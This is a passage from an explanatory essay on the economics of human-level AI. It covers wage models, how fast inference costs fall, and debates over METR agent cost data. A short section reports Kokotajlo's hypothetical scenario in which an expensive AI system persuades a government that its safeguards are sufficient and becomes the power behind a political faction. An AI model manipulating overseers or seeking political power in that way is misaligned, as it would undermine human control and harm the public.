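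AI may not drive up the price of land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply, such as land. The rent on the fixed good rises only if people spend less in total on the automated good as it gets cheaper. If its price halves and they buy 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less and have money left over to bid for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend more and rents fall.

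Song also shows that the rent on a fixed stock of chips falls towards zero if people want only a limited amount of the automated good and each chip becomes more and more productive. The rent lasts only if computing capacity still limits how much of the good people can get. Song's model does not focus on wages, but the result matters for Restrepo's model, in which human work keeps its value because it saves valuable computing power.

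Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed per hour of work. Zhu notes that if this need keeps shrinking while the rental price of computing power stays the same, the limit on wages tends to zero. In Restrepo's model, however, the price would rise. If every job needed half as much computing power, each unit would do twice as much work and be worth twice as much, so the limit on wages, A × α, would not change. A worker loses when AI's efficiency improves more at that worker's job than at other jobs.

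Byrnes notes that people could live on investments, charity or state payments even if their labour were worth almost nothing.

### Physical work and human checking

Human labour would keep a share of income if computers could never do some bottleneck work. *Moravec’s Paradox and Restrepo’s Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's model so that some physical tasks would take infinite computing power to automate. Labour's share then settles at a positive constant instead of falling to zero. People who did those tasks would become more valuable as everything else became plentiful.

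*The AI industrial explosion part 5* estimates that only 33% of tasks would need movement and manual dexterity in an economy devoted to building chips, robots and the industry behind them. About half of that manual work would be in factories, 32% outdoors and 18% in maintenance and repair. The post argues that AGI could do most of it with machines not much better than existing ones, partly because people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld. But it does not go through the construction tasks one by one, and it says repairs are especially hard to automate because breakdowns are never routine.

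*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a different bottleneck, the human time needed to check AI's work, which does not get cheaper when computing power does.

Cunningham replies to such arguments that if some essential work still needs a person, AGI has not arrived yet. That is true under his definition and Restrepo's, which both include physical work. But a system that can do only intellectual work could still push an engineer's pay down to $10 a day while an electrician who repairs data centres earns more than ever.

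## Two thought experiments: $200 a page and $1,000 an hour

Restrepo's model describes where wages end up after computing power has grown for a long time. The first few years of human-level AI could look quite different, because it might be too expensive for almost anyone to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, asked about those years on the forum LessWrong on 9 October 2020 (mirrored at GreaterWrong, 2020).

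Kokotajlo imagined that developers kept making language models larger until a "GPT-6" could predict internet text better than the best humans and answer questions that seem to need long chains of reasoning. With the right prompt, it could also write new proofs, code and strategic advice as good as the best it had read. Running it would take a giant computing cluster, so each page of output would cost $200. He later added prices of $2,000 and $20,000. (This GPT-6 shares only its name with the models OpenAI now sells.)

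He wanted to know whether "expensive AGI" differs importantly from the usual scenario, which he priced at $2 a page. That price matches a rough calculation from the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, could write about 500 pages for a dollar's worth of electricity and hardware, so a model that needed a thousand times as much computing power would cost $2 a page.

### How many pages make a day's work

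A price per page gives the unit cost only if we know how many pages a day's work takes. A skilled person might finish two pages a day. But if the model also has to write out its reasoning, at the 380 words a minute that Epoch AI assumed for human thought, it will write about 365 pages of 500 words in eight hours.

| Price per page | Day's work of 2 pages | Day's work of 365 pages |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $400 | $73,000 |
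| $2,000 | $4,000 | $730,000 |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | $7.3 million |

At $200 a page, the system costs either less than half as much as the $960 engineer or 76 times as much. Most of the people who answered Kokotajlo counted only finished pages. But one expected such a model to use part of its text as working memory, which is roughly how current models reason, and whoever runs the model has to pay for that text too.

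### What people would buy

One commenter estimated that a typical mathematician earns about $100,000 and publishes at most 100 pages a year, so a page of published mathematics costs about $1,000 in salary. The commenter concluded that if a page from the machine costs $200, employers will fire every theoretical scientist, and also journalists, lawyers, accountants and anyone else whose job depends on writing well.

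The figure for mathematics is reasonable, and perhaps low, since someone who publishes 25 pages a year on the same salary costs $4,000 a page. But the mathematician's salary also covers failed attempts. The machine's owner pays $200 for every page, good or bad, so if only one page in five is publishable, the machine costs $1,000 per published page, the same as the mathematician. At $2,000 a page, the machine would cost twice as much as the mathematician even if every page were good.

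The conclusion also doesn't apply to everyone who writes. A reporter who earns $300 a day and writes two pages in that time costs $150 a page, less than the machine's $200. Another commenter saw little to gain from replacing the average person at $200 a page, but thought that a system that matched humans on average would probably outperform them on some problems.

Several answers proposed uses that would still be worthwhile at $20,000 a page. One was reference works such as Wikipedia and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. A twenty-page article would cost $400,000, or 40 cents per reader if a million people read it. But Wikipedia's volunteers write for free, so the AI would have to produce something they can't.

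Another proposal was to have the system review business plans for inventors and investors. The commenter expected this to become very common even above $20,000 a page, because most companies fail and a success can be worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If a successful company would be worth $100 million, a ten-page review that costs $200,000 breaks even if it raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. As with the million-dollar worker, the review is worth its price only if it finds a flaw that a human consultant would have missed.

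Some valuable answers are also much shorter than a page. A reply from a lawyer or financial adviser might take 25 words, a twentieth of a page. That would cost $10 at Kokotajlo's lowest price and $1,000 at the highest.

The commenter who suggested reference works also expected intelligence agencies to be heavy users, because the United States has too few translators of languages such as Mandarin. The commenter thought a high price would favour truth over propaganda, because falsehoods, which are normally quick and cheap to produce, would cost as much as the truth if the machine wrote them. That seems too hopeful, since people could still write cheap falsehoods themselves.

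### Would the price fall before anything important happened?

Kokotajlo expected the price to drop by orders of magnitude within a few years, after which employers would automate many jobs. He was fairly sure, however, that the world would change drastically before then. The opposing view is that little changes until the cost comes down, and that the delay is good for safety because people gain experience with a capable system while few copies are running. (The philosopher Toby Ord has since made a similar argument for a period of study.)

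The most obvious way Kokotajlo could be right is through AI research. One commenter who answered his question described how a developer might retrain GPT-6 to pursue goals, such as giving good advice, instead of only imitating text. The developer could then build a larger, superhuman version worth $20,000 a page. The commenter expected this to take at least several months and probably more than a year. Another commenter suggested paying $200 for a page of ideas that a brilliant researcher might have written on making language models more efficient, but doubted that this would beat fully automated searches for better designs.

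In a later interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that AI companies plan to automate AI research first so that they can move faster. The first copies of a human-level system would then work on AI research, which most affects their own price.

The price of a page might matter little for this work. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 pages, each containing one idea, and spends $50,000 on computing power to test each idea. The tests cost $50 million. The pages add $200,000 at $200 each, or $20 million at $20,000 each, so a hundredfold increase in the price of a page raises the total by only about 40%. But the tests would cost the same if the ideas came from people. Researchers who already have more ideas than they can test would gain little from the machine unless its ideas were better than theirs.

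Expecting a quiet delay means assuming that the machine helps with research little more than people hired with the same money would, and that its price falls slowly. If the price falls tenfold a year, a $20,000 page costs $200 after two years, which leaves little time to learn anything. If it halves every year, the same fall takes more than six and a half years.

Kokotajlo's view requires the decisive events to happen faster than the price falls. If a superhuman successor takes a year or two to build, he and his opponents disagree most when prices fall slowly, because he expects the outcome to be settled early in the period they hope to use for study. But prices are unlikely to fall slowly if AI research assistants are very effective, because cheaper inference is one of the first things a developer would ask them to work on.

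The price would also limit the safety benefit, because researchers studying how the system behaves would have to pay for its answers. Ten thousand pages would cost $2 million at the lowest price and $200 million at the highest. Universities and small research groups could not afford $200 million, so the developer would have most of the experience with the system.

### Power without mass automation

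Kokotajlo has also argued that an AI system could gain decisive political influence before it had much effect on the economy. He reasons that automating many jobs requires a machine cheaper than people, but that a single very smart system might be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day. He thinks that what he calls the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before world economic growth speeds up.

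In one of his scenarios, a government works with a technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres to build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system persuades the government that its safeguards are sufficient, and the point of no return passes. The economy changes much more slowly, because the system is too expensive for most work and its operators need time to obtain more computing power.

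For comparison, Kokotajlo points to European colonial expansion. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on his reading world economic growth did not speed up much until around 1850. One commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700, at least in Britain, where the population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700.

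The scenario shows that a high price does not rule out a political takeover, but it assumes that the system is clever enough to carry one out. Politicians already have human advisers, who cost far less than a million dollars a day. A system only as persuasive as a good adviser would give its faction little that it couldn't get by hiring people, so the argument holds only if the system is better at politics than people are or can use its position in ways an adviser can't.

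### $1,000 an hour and $1 an hour

Steve Newman wrote in his essay on Second Thoughts that a human-level system would be "a laboratory curiosity" at $1,000 an hour and "profoundly transformative" at $1 an hour. He chose these figures because most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour. Over an eight-hour day, the first system would cost $8,000, about eight times the engineer's pay, and the second would cost $8, less than a hundredth of it. Newman estimated that the price would take six years to fall from $1,000 to $1 an hour.

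A footnote exempts superhuman systems, which "might be much more than a curiosity" at $1,000 an hour. This exemption is large because the first system to match people at everything will probably be far ahead of them at something, and customers would pay for that. One person who answered Kokotajlo pointed out that a machine that predicts text better than any human is already superhuman in one respect.

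The first system also might not cost anything like $1,000 an hour. After OpenAI released GPT-4, one forum commenter supposed that a human-level model would cost 300 times as much to train and to run. The price per thousand tokens written would then be $18, compared with 6 cents for GPT-4. Writing at the speed of human speech, about 130 words a minute, the model would cost $187 an hour, which is less than some executives and elite professionals earn.

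A reply noted that developers would spend part of the larger training budget on more data, so the model might be only 15 times as big. That would lower the cost to about $9 an hour. But the reply added that an early system might also use far more computation for each answer, which could raise the cost by several factors of ten.

### Matching effects to numbers of copies

Newman argues that a forecast of AGI should describe how it spreads, because each effect requires a different number of copies. A few systems might be enough to design a biological weapon, but they would also have to understand the practical problems of making and spreading it. Upending the economy would take many millions of systems, probably with robot bodies. He leaves open whether AI would need thousands of virtual workers or millions to greatly speed up its own development, and says that their talent matters too.

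The price at which each effect becomes affordable also depends on who is paying:

*highest affordable price per hour = yearly budget ÷ (number of copies × hours each copy works in a year)*

The table uses invented budgets and assumes that each copy works eight hours a day, every day of the year.

| Use | Copies | Yearly budget | Highest affordable price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon design by a small group | 10 | $3 million | about $100 |
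| Weapon design by a state | 10 | $300 million | about $10,000 |
| AI research, if thousands are enough | 5,000 | $15 billion | about $1,000 |
| AI research, if it takes a million | 1,000,000 | $15 billion | about $5 |
| Work across the economy | 50 million | $10 trillion | about $70 |

At $1,000 an hour, the state could afford its weapon designers and the developer might be able to speed up its research, but hardly anyone would lose a job to the system. At $70 an hour, the small group could also afford ten copies, but a developer that needed a million researchers would still have to wait for a lower price. No single price separates a harmless system from a transformative one, because a price too high for one use may be easily affordable for another, and a buyer with more money can act sooner.

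Even for jobs alone, there is no single price threshold because wages differ so much, and a low price doesn't guarantee that employers will use the system. Newman lists nine other conditions, including reliability, the ability to work without supervision, and adoption by businesses, some of which still used fax machines in 2023. He gives the example of radiologists, whose job prospects had barely changed eleven years after a famous 2012 advance in image recognition. This was partly because radiologists also have to explain their findings to other doctors, and because each hospital has its own systems and restricts access to its data. Newman writes that a human-level system could handle much of this itself but might still need training on the job.

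Newman was responding to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in the Open Philanthropy contest. They kept the contest's condition that the AI cost no more than a human, and multiplied the probabilities of the many steps they thought transformative AGI required. Newman describes their forecast as one about human-level robots available in large numbers for under $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this a much higher bar than "expensive superhuman AGI". Their estimate of less than 1% therefore applies to the last row of the table, and it could be correct even if a government were running ten very expensive copies well before 2043.

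## How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Newman's six-year estimate, in his essay on Second Thoughts, assumes that the cost of running a given level of AI falls about tenfold every two years. Nobody can check this on a human-level system until one exists, but several groups have tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. A well-known case is OpenAI's o3, whose first results were impressive and very expensive.

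### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT models took four years to go from solving 0% of them to solving 5%. In December 2024, a preview of o3 solved 75.7% of a set of 100 puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. To get that score, o3 worked through each puzzle six times. When it worked through each one 1,024 times, using about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%.

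OpenAI never sold this preview, and the version of o3 it released in April 2025 was different. ARC Prize therefore estimated the cost by applying another OpenAI model's price to the number of tokens o3 had used, and it has changed that price twice. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the first estimate as $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. The table applies each price to the 100-puzzle set.

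| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle at 75.7% | Cost per puzzle at 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Sherwood News reported the first revision as a jump from about $3,400 to as much as $30,000 a puzzle, although o3 had not used a single extra token. (One line of ARC Prize's own table, for the public puzzles, still seems to use the March price.)

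ARC Prize paid people about $5 a puzzle, so on the latest estimate, o3 cost about five times as much as a person for the lower score and about 900 times as much for the higher one.

About a year after the preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% at 67 cents a puzzle, as Aigazine reported from the ARC-AGI leaderboard. The cost had fallen 40-fold from the corrected $27, for a score three points lower. The machine went from five times the cost of a person to about an eighth of it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts", but that figure compares 67 cents with the March estimate of $200.

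The higher score has also become cheap. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% at "a negligible cost per task". If negligible means less than $5, this level of ability went from costing 900 times as much as a person to costing less than a person within 19 months.

Testing the best models on the newest problems remains expensive. A later benchmark requires the system to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra's two runs on it cost $19,000 and $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The cheaper of o3's two runs on the 100 puzzles had cost $2,680.

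### Estimates of the yearly fall

One benchmark could easily be a special case. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost of a fixed score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

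Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. At their average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

The rate also depends on the subject and on how long ago AI first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost falls 7- to 10-fold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

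In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated an even faster fall. A given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, by its estimate, and the fall was speeding up. The estimate used data on cost per task from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and tracks their prices.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a slower rate, with the price of a fixed level of ability falling 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The estimate counts all the tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, including the long chains of reasoning that newer models write. Here too, prices fell fastest at the highest level of ability: 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

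Two price indices show even smaller falls. They average over many models on sale instead of following the cheapest one that reaches a given score. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices per token fall by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, puts the fall at about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with none in the last six months of that period. Zhu's data on prices per completed task did not establish any decline. But they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest for their ability, so they could not be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

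An employer deciding whether to replace a worker needs only one system that is good enough, so the price of the cheapest such system matters more than an index of prices across the market. That is a reason to prefer the faster estimates here, as long as the tests resemble the work.

The indices also show that a given model's price hardly falls after release. Two heavily used models became more expensive when their developers ended promotional launch prices. Customers get most of the savings by switching to newer models. The first human-level system might therefore never become cheap itself, and employers would have to check that each cheaper successor could do the same job.

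### Why the cost falls

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in price. Each year they deliver about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar, while better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed score to about a third. Gundlach and colleagues separated the two effects using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers cannot charge much more than the running cost. The researchers divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in chips and attributed the rest to algorithms. The result is quite uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that algorithms cut the cost 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

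"Algorithms" here means every technical improvement except those to the chips. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters, the numbers learned in training, for each token. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Another method has a small, fast model predict the next few tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. This can raise the output of the same chips by 60% to 100%, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

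Developers also use distillation, in which a large model answers many questions and they train a smaller one to give similar answers. The small model gains much of the large model's ability but needs far less computation per token. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that the cost of GPT-5.4's level of ability fell 13-fold in four months. It attributes the drop to distillation and to GPT-5.6's own work on the software that runs it.

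Small models have caught up quickly so far. The best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models overall by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Distilling a very expensive system might be slower, because somebody has to pay for its answers. A million pages of training material would cost $200 million at Kokotajlo's $200 a page and $20 billion at $20,000 a page. The developer could save money by reusing pages that customers had already bought, if its contracts allowed that.

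Improvements in chips and algorithms together account for a fall of about 3.9-fold a year (1.3 × 3). Gundlach and colleagues measured a fall of 5- to 10-fold, so something else must contribute a further factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. They attribute it to competition, which forces companies to accept smaller profits. This cannot continue for long, because a company can give up its margin only once. If OpenAI's gross margin on running its models is 48%, as the outside estimate for late 2025 suggests, giving up all of it would roughly halve its prices.

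A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that prices may be low because investors are covering the companies' losses. The same margin is some evidence against this, though only for one company over five months. OpenAI's losses could come from training and research rather than from low prices.

### How long a system would stay expensive

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a target is

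*years = ln(starting cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor)*

where ln is the natural logarithm and the yearly factor is the number by which the cost is divided each year. For ARC-AGI at the lower score, the starting cost was $27, the target was the $5 paid to people, and the yearly factor was about 40. The formula gives an expensive period of five and a half months.

Newman built his yearly factor from two trends. Chips delivered 27% more computing power per dollar each year, and algorithms became twice as efficient every nine months, which is 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 1.27 by 2.5 gives about 3.2 a year, or tenfold in two years. At that rate, the fall from $1,000 an hour to $1, which is three tenfold drops, takes about six years. With a yearly factor of 13, it takes 2.7 years.

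| Source of the rate | Yearly factor | Years from $1,000 an hour to $1 | Years from $1,000,000 a day to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 1.7 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Newman | 3.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, chips and algorithms only | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, full fall | 5 to 10 | 3 to 4.3 | 4 to 5.7 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| CatalystNeuro | 30 | 2 | 2.7 |

An error in the starting cost matters less than an error in how fast the cost falls. If the first human-level system costs ten times as much as expected, the wait for a cheap one grows by two years at Newman's rate and by less than eleven months at Roodman and Bye's.

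The rate may not stay constant, though. Suppose the cost of the million-dollar worker follows the pattern that Roodman and Bye found, falling 75-fold a year at first, slowing steadily over two years to 4.7-fold a year, and then continuing at that rate. After two years the worker costs about $2,900 a day. It matches the $960 engineer's cost after 2.7 years, the same as at a constant 13-fold a year, but takes almost 4.2 years to reach $100, compared with 3.6. So this slowdown would hardly change when the system becomes competitive with an engineer, but it would delay when nearly everyone could afford it.

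A general slowdown would be more serious. Newman warned in 2023 that chips were improving more slowly and that the easy gains in their design might be running out. Most of the price falls measured since then have been faster than he estimated. Zhu found flat prices in the first half of 2026, which could be an early sign of a slowdown, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a moderate fall.

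### From test scores to whole jobs

Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. One reason is that developers can train their models for the tests. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize does not know how much that helped. Zhu found that six of nine benchmarks showed a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Without those six, the estimated price fell much more slowly under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. If a small model has partly memorised a test, its low price on that test is a poor guide to its price on other work.

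A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark results. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to *Our latest work*. The cost of reaching a fixed test score can fall a thousandfold while the cost of having AI do the whole job stays undefined, because no system can yet do it.

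Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article argued that the price of open-ended work includes failed attempts, software that checks the results and a person who approves them. The reader expected this total to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. How much the added costs matter depends on the target price. Suppose the million-dollar worker needs an hour of an engineer's time each day, at $120. For the total to match the engineer's $960 a day, the worker's own cost has to fall to $840 instead of $960, which takes about three weeks longer at 13-fold a year. The total can't fall to $100 a day, however, as long as the engineer's hour costs $120.

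The newest agents may even be getting more expensive per hour of work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. The first human-level system will be one of the leading models when it appears. If developers are still willing to spend more and more on each answer, that system will probably be very expensive to run at first, and its cost will fall from there.

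### When demand outruns the supply of chips

These calculations would be too optimistic for customers if chips were scarce. In its article on a compute crunch, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contained. Demand at current prices might be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Both ranges are very wide, but the growth rates suggest a shortage, since capacity for a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold.

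Agents are especially likely to run into this limit because they work with long texts. To write each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the stored text from memory, so slow or scarce memory can limit output even when processing power is plentiful. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the longest Epoch AI considered, the chips would have trouble meeting the potential demand from programmers alone.

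More recent figures are slightly better. According to Epoch AI's summary of a November 2026 analysis, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Demand for chips still exceeds supply.

A shortage of computing capacity could cancel most of the savings from better algorithms. Suppose demand at a constant price grows tenfold a year, capacity grows 3.4-fold, and doubling the price halves the amount people want to buy. The price of running a given model must then rise 2.9-fold a year to keep demand within capacity. If better algorithms each year let a model a third of the size do the same work with a third of the computation, the price of that work falls by only about 2% a year. If capacity instead grows 4.6-fold a year, the price falls by 28%.

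This probably overstates the effect. Epoch AI notes that part of the growth in demand comes from AI becoming cheaper and more useful, and the prices that Roodman and Bye tracked were still falling fast in 2026. Epoch AI expects a crunch to raise the price of the largest models. It expects companies to reserve those models for valuable work such as coding, and everyday users to move to smaller models that soon become as good as today's best.

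A human-level system could increase demand much more suddenly than this, and Newman points out that chip production can take many years to expand. By late 2022, the Dutch company ASML had built only about 150 of the $200 million machines that make the most advanced chips, and it expected to make about 60 in 2023. If production expanded that slowly, then for years a human-level system could cost less to run than an engineer's wage while customers paid far more than that wage to use it.

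## What current AI agents cost beside human workers

AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, already finish jobs that would take a person hours. METR has timed people and agents on the same tasks. Toby Ord concluded from its data in 2025 that the best agents were probably becoming too expensive to be practical. A 2026 reply concluded that they cost about 3% as much as the people they could replace.

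### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a person needs. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed at each one. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length.

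An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

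METR aims to measure the best each model can do, so it gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to stop rising. If an agent stops improving after spending $5 on a task, raising its limit from $5 to $50 won't change its time horizon but could make the bill up to ten times as large. METR spends just enough on some models and many times more than necessary on others, so its total spending doesn't show the least that each result could have cost.

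### Ord's hourly cost

METR explained this problem to Ord when he asked for its cost data. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used one of METR's charts instead. It shows how each model's time horizon grows as the limit on spending per task goes up. Ord calculated

*hourly cost = spending per task ÷ time horizon*

Hourly cost here means cost per hour of human work. If a model needs $20 per task to reach a two-hour horizon, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes each task in ten minutes.

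Ord marked two points on each model's curve. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest. After that, each extra dollar lengthens the horizon by less and less, until the model reaches its "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. (Ord acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.)

A human software engineer cost $120 an hour on the chart. At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for o3. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate.

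Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord argues that if this continues, practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend.

The delay might be short. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that every model in Ord's sample was among the best available when it came out. Later models can do the same work for much less. If the cost of a fixed ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, o3's $350 an hour would fall to the engineer's $120 in six to eight months. The delay would get longer only if each new record-setting model started at a higher multiple of human cost than the last.

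Ord also doubted the data because METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the price of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. He thought the true costs might be several times lower, and those two models account for much of the upward trend. Ord called his evidence "moderate" in December 2025 but later described it as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

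People charge more for longer tasks, so a rising cost per task is not in itself a problem. Greenblatt (2026) argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the important question is whether agents are using more computation relative to what a person would cost. Ord's hourly cost adjusts for task length but can still mislead. Suppose an old model reaches its limit at one-hour tasks, which cost $5 each. A new model does one-hour tasks for $2 and reaches its limit at ten-hour tasks, which cost $100 each. The hourly cost at the limit has doubled from $5 to $10, although the new model is cheaper at everything the old one could do.

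In a discussion with Ord, Greenblatt added that METR's chart shows what agents achieve when they are cut off partway. An agent that knew its budget in advance might plan differently, as a person would if given a day for a project instead of a week. The chart therefore probably underestimates what agents can do on a small budget. Ord accepted that the curves don't show the best possible performance at each cost.

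### The case for 3%

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published the reply to Ord on its blog on 27 March 2026. The reply uses METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, it takes successful runs on tasks about as long as the model's time horizon, estimates what each run cost, and divides that by what a person would be paid to do the task. For the best models of the time, the typical ratio was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At $120 an hour for the engineer, 3% comes to $3.60 an hour, or about $29 for an eight-hour day.

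The reply also asks how much slower progress would be if companies refused to pay more than a small fraction of human cost. A task counts only if the model completes it within the cap:

*chance of affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap*

If a model succeeds at 60% of two-hour tasks and 80% of those successes fall within the cost cap, its chance of succeeding within the cap is 48%. Its affordable horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%, is therefore slightly under two hours. Redwood Research found that this horizon doubled about every three months even with a cap of 1/32 of human cost, or $3.75 per hour of the engineer's work. It grew at almost the same rate with looser caps or none. At that rate, a cap that halves the horizon delays agents by about three months in reaching any given task length.

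### Why the two methods disagree about GPT-5

On tasks that take a person one to two hours, GPT-5's median successful run cost $1.29. But under Ord's method, GPT-5 reaches a time horizon in that range only with a spending limit of more than $10 per task. For a task that takes a person 90 minutes, the first figure works out to 86 cents per hour of human work and the second to at least $6.70.

The methods disagree because a time horizon depends on tasks of every length. For a $10 limit, METR's chart counts every run that is unfinished after spending $10 as a failure, so an agent that would have completed an eight-hour task for $40 fails it. These failures lower the fitted curve and shorten the horizon, although the agent is as good at two-hour tasks as before.

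An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent's successful runs always cost $5 for each hour the task would take a person. METR tests the agent on equal numbers of tasks that take a person one, two, four and eight hours. With no spending limit, it succeeds at 67%, 50%, 33% and 20% of them, so its time horizon is two hours. The table shows the results when METR imposes a limit and refits the curve.

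| Limit per task | Successes that become failures | Measured horizon | Limit ÷ horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | four-hour and eight-hour tasks | 1.5 hours | $6.50 an hour |
| $20 | eight-hour tasks | 1.8 hours | $11 an hour |
| $40 | none | 2 hours | $20 an hour |

Ord's method overstates the agent's cost by a factor of up to four. It also makes the hourly cost appear to rise as the horizon grows, although the actual cost stays at $5.

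In METR's data, GPT-5's time horizon grows from about two hours to three and a half as the spending limit rises above $10, mostly because GPT-5 has time to finish tasks that take a person four to sixteen hours. Redwood Research estimated that dividing the limit by the horizon overstates the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

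The reply seems right about this. Ord's figure is the amount an employer must be willing to spend per task to get all of the performance METR measured. An employer who has only two-hour tasks can set a much lower spending limit, and most successful runs will cost less than the limit.

### Failed attempts and human checking

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, but whoever runs the agent also pays for the failures. If the agent can try again until it succeeds, the average cost of a success is

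*cost of a successful run + cost of a failed run × (chance of failure ÷ chance of success)*

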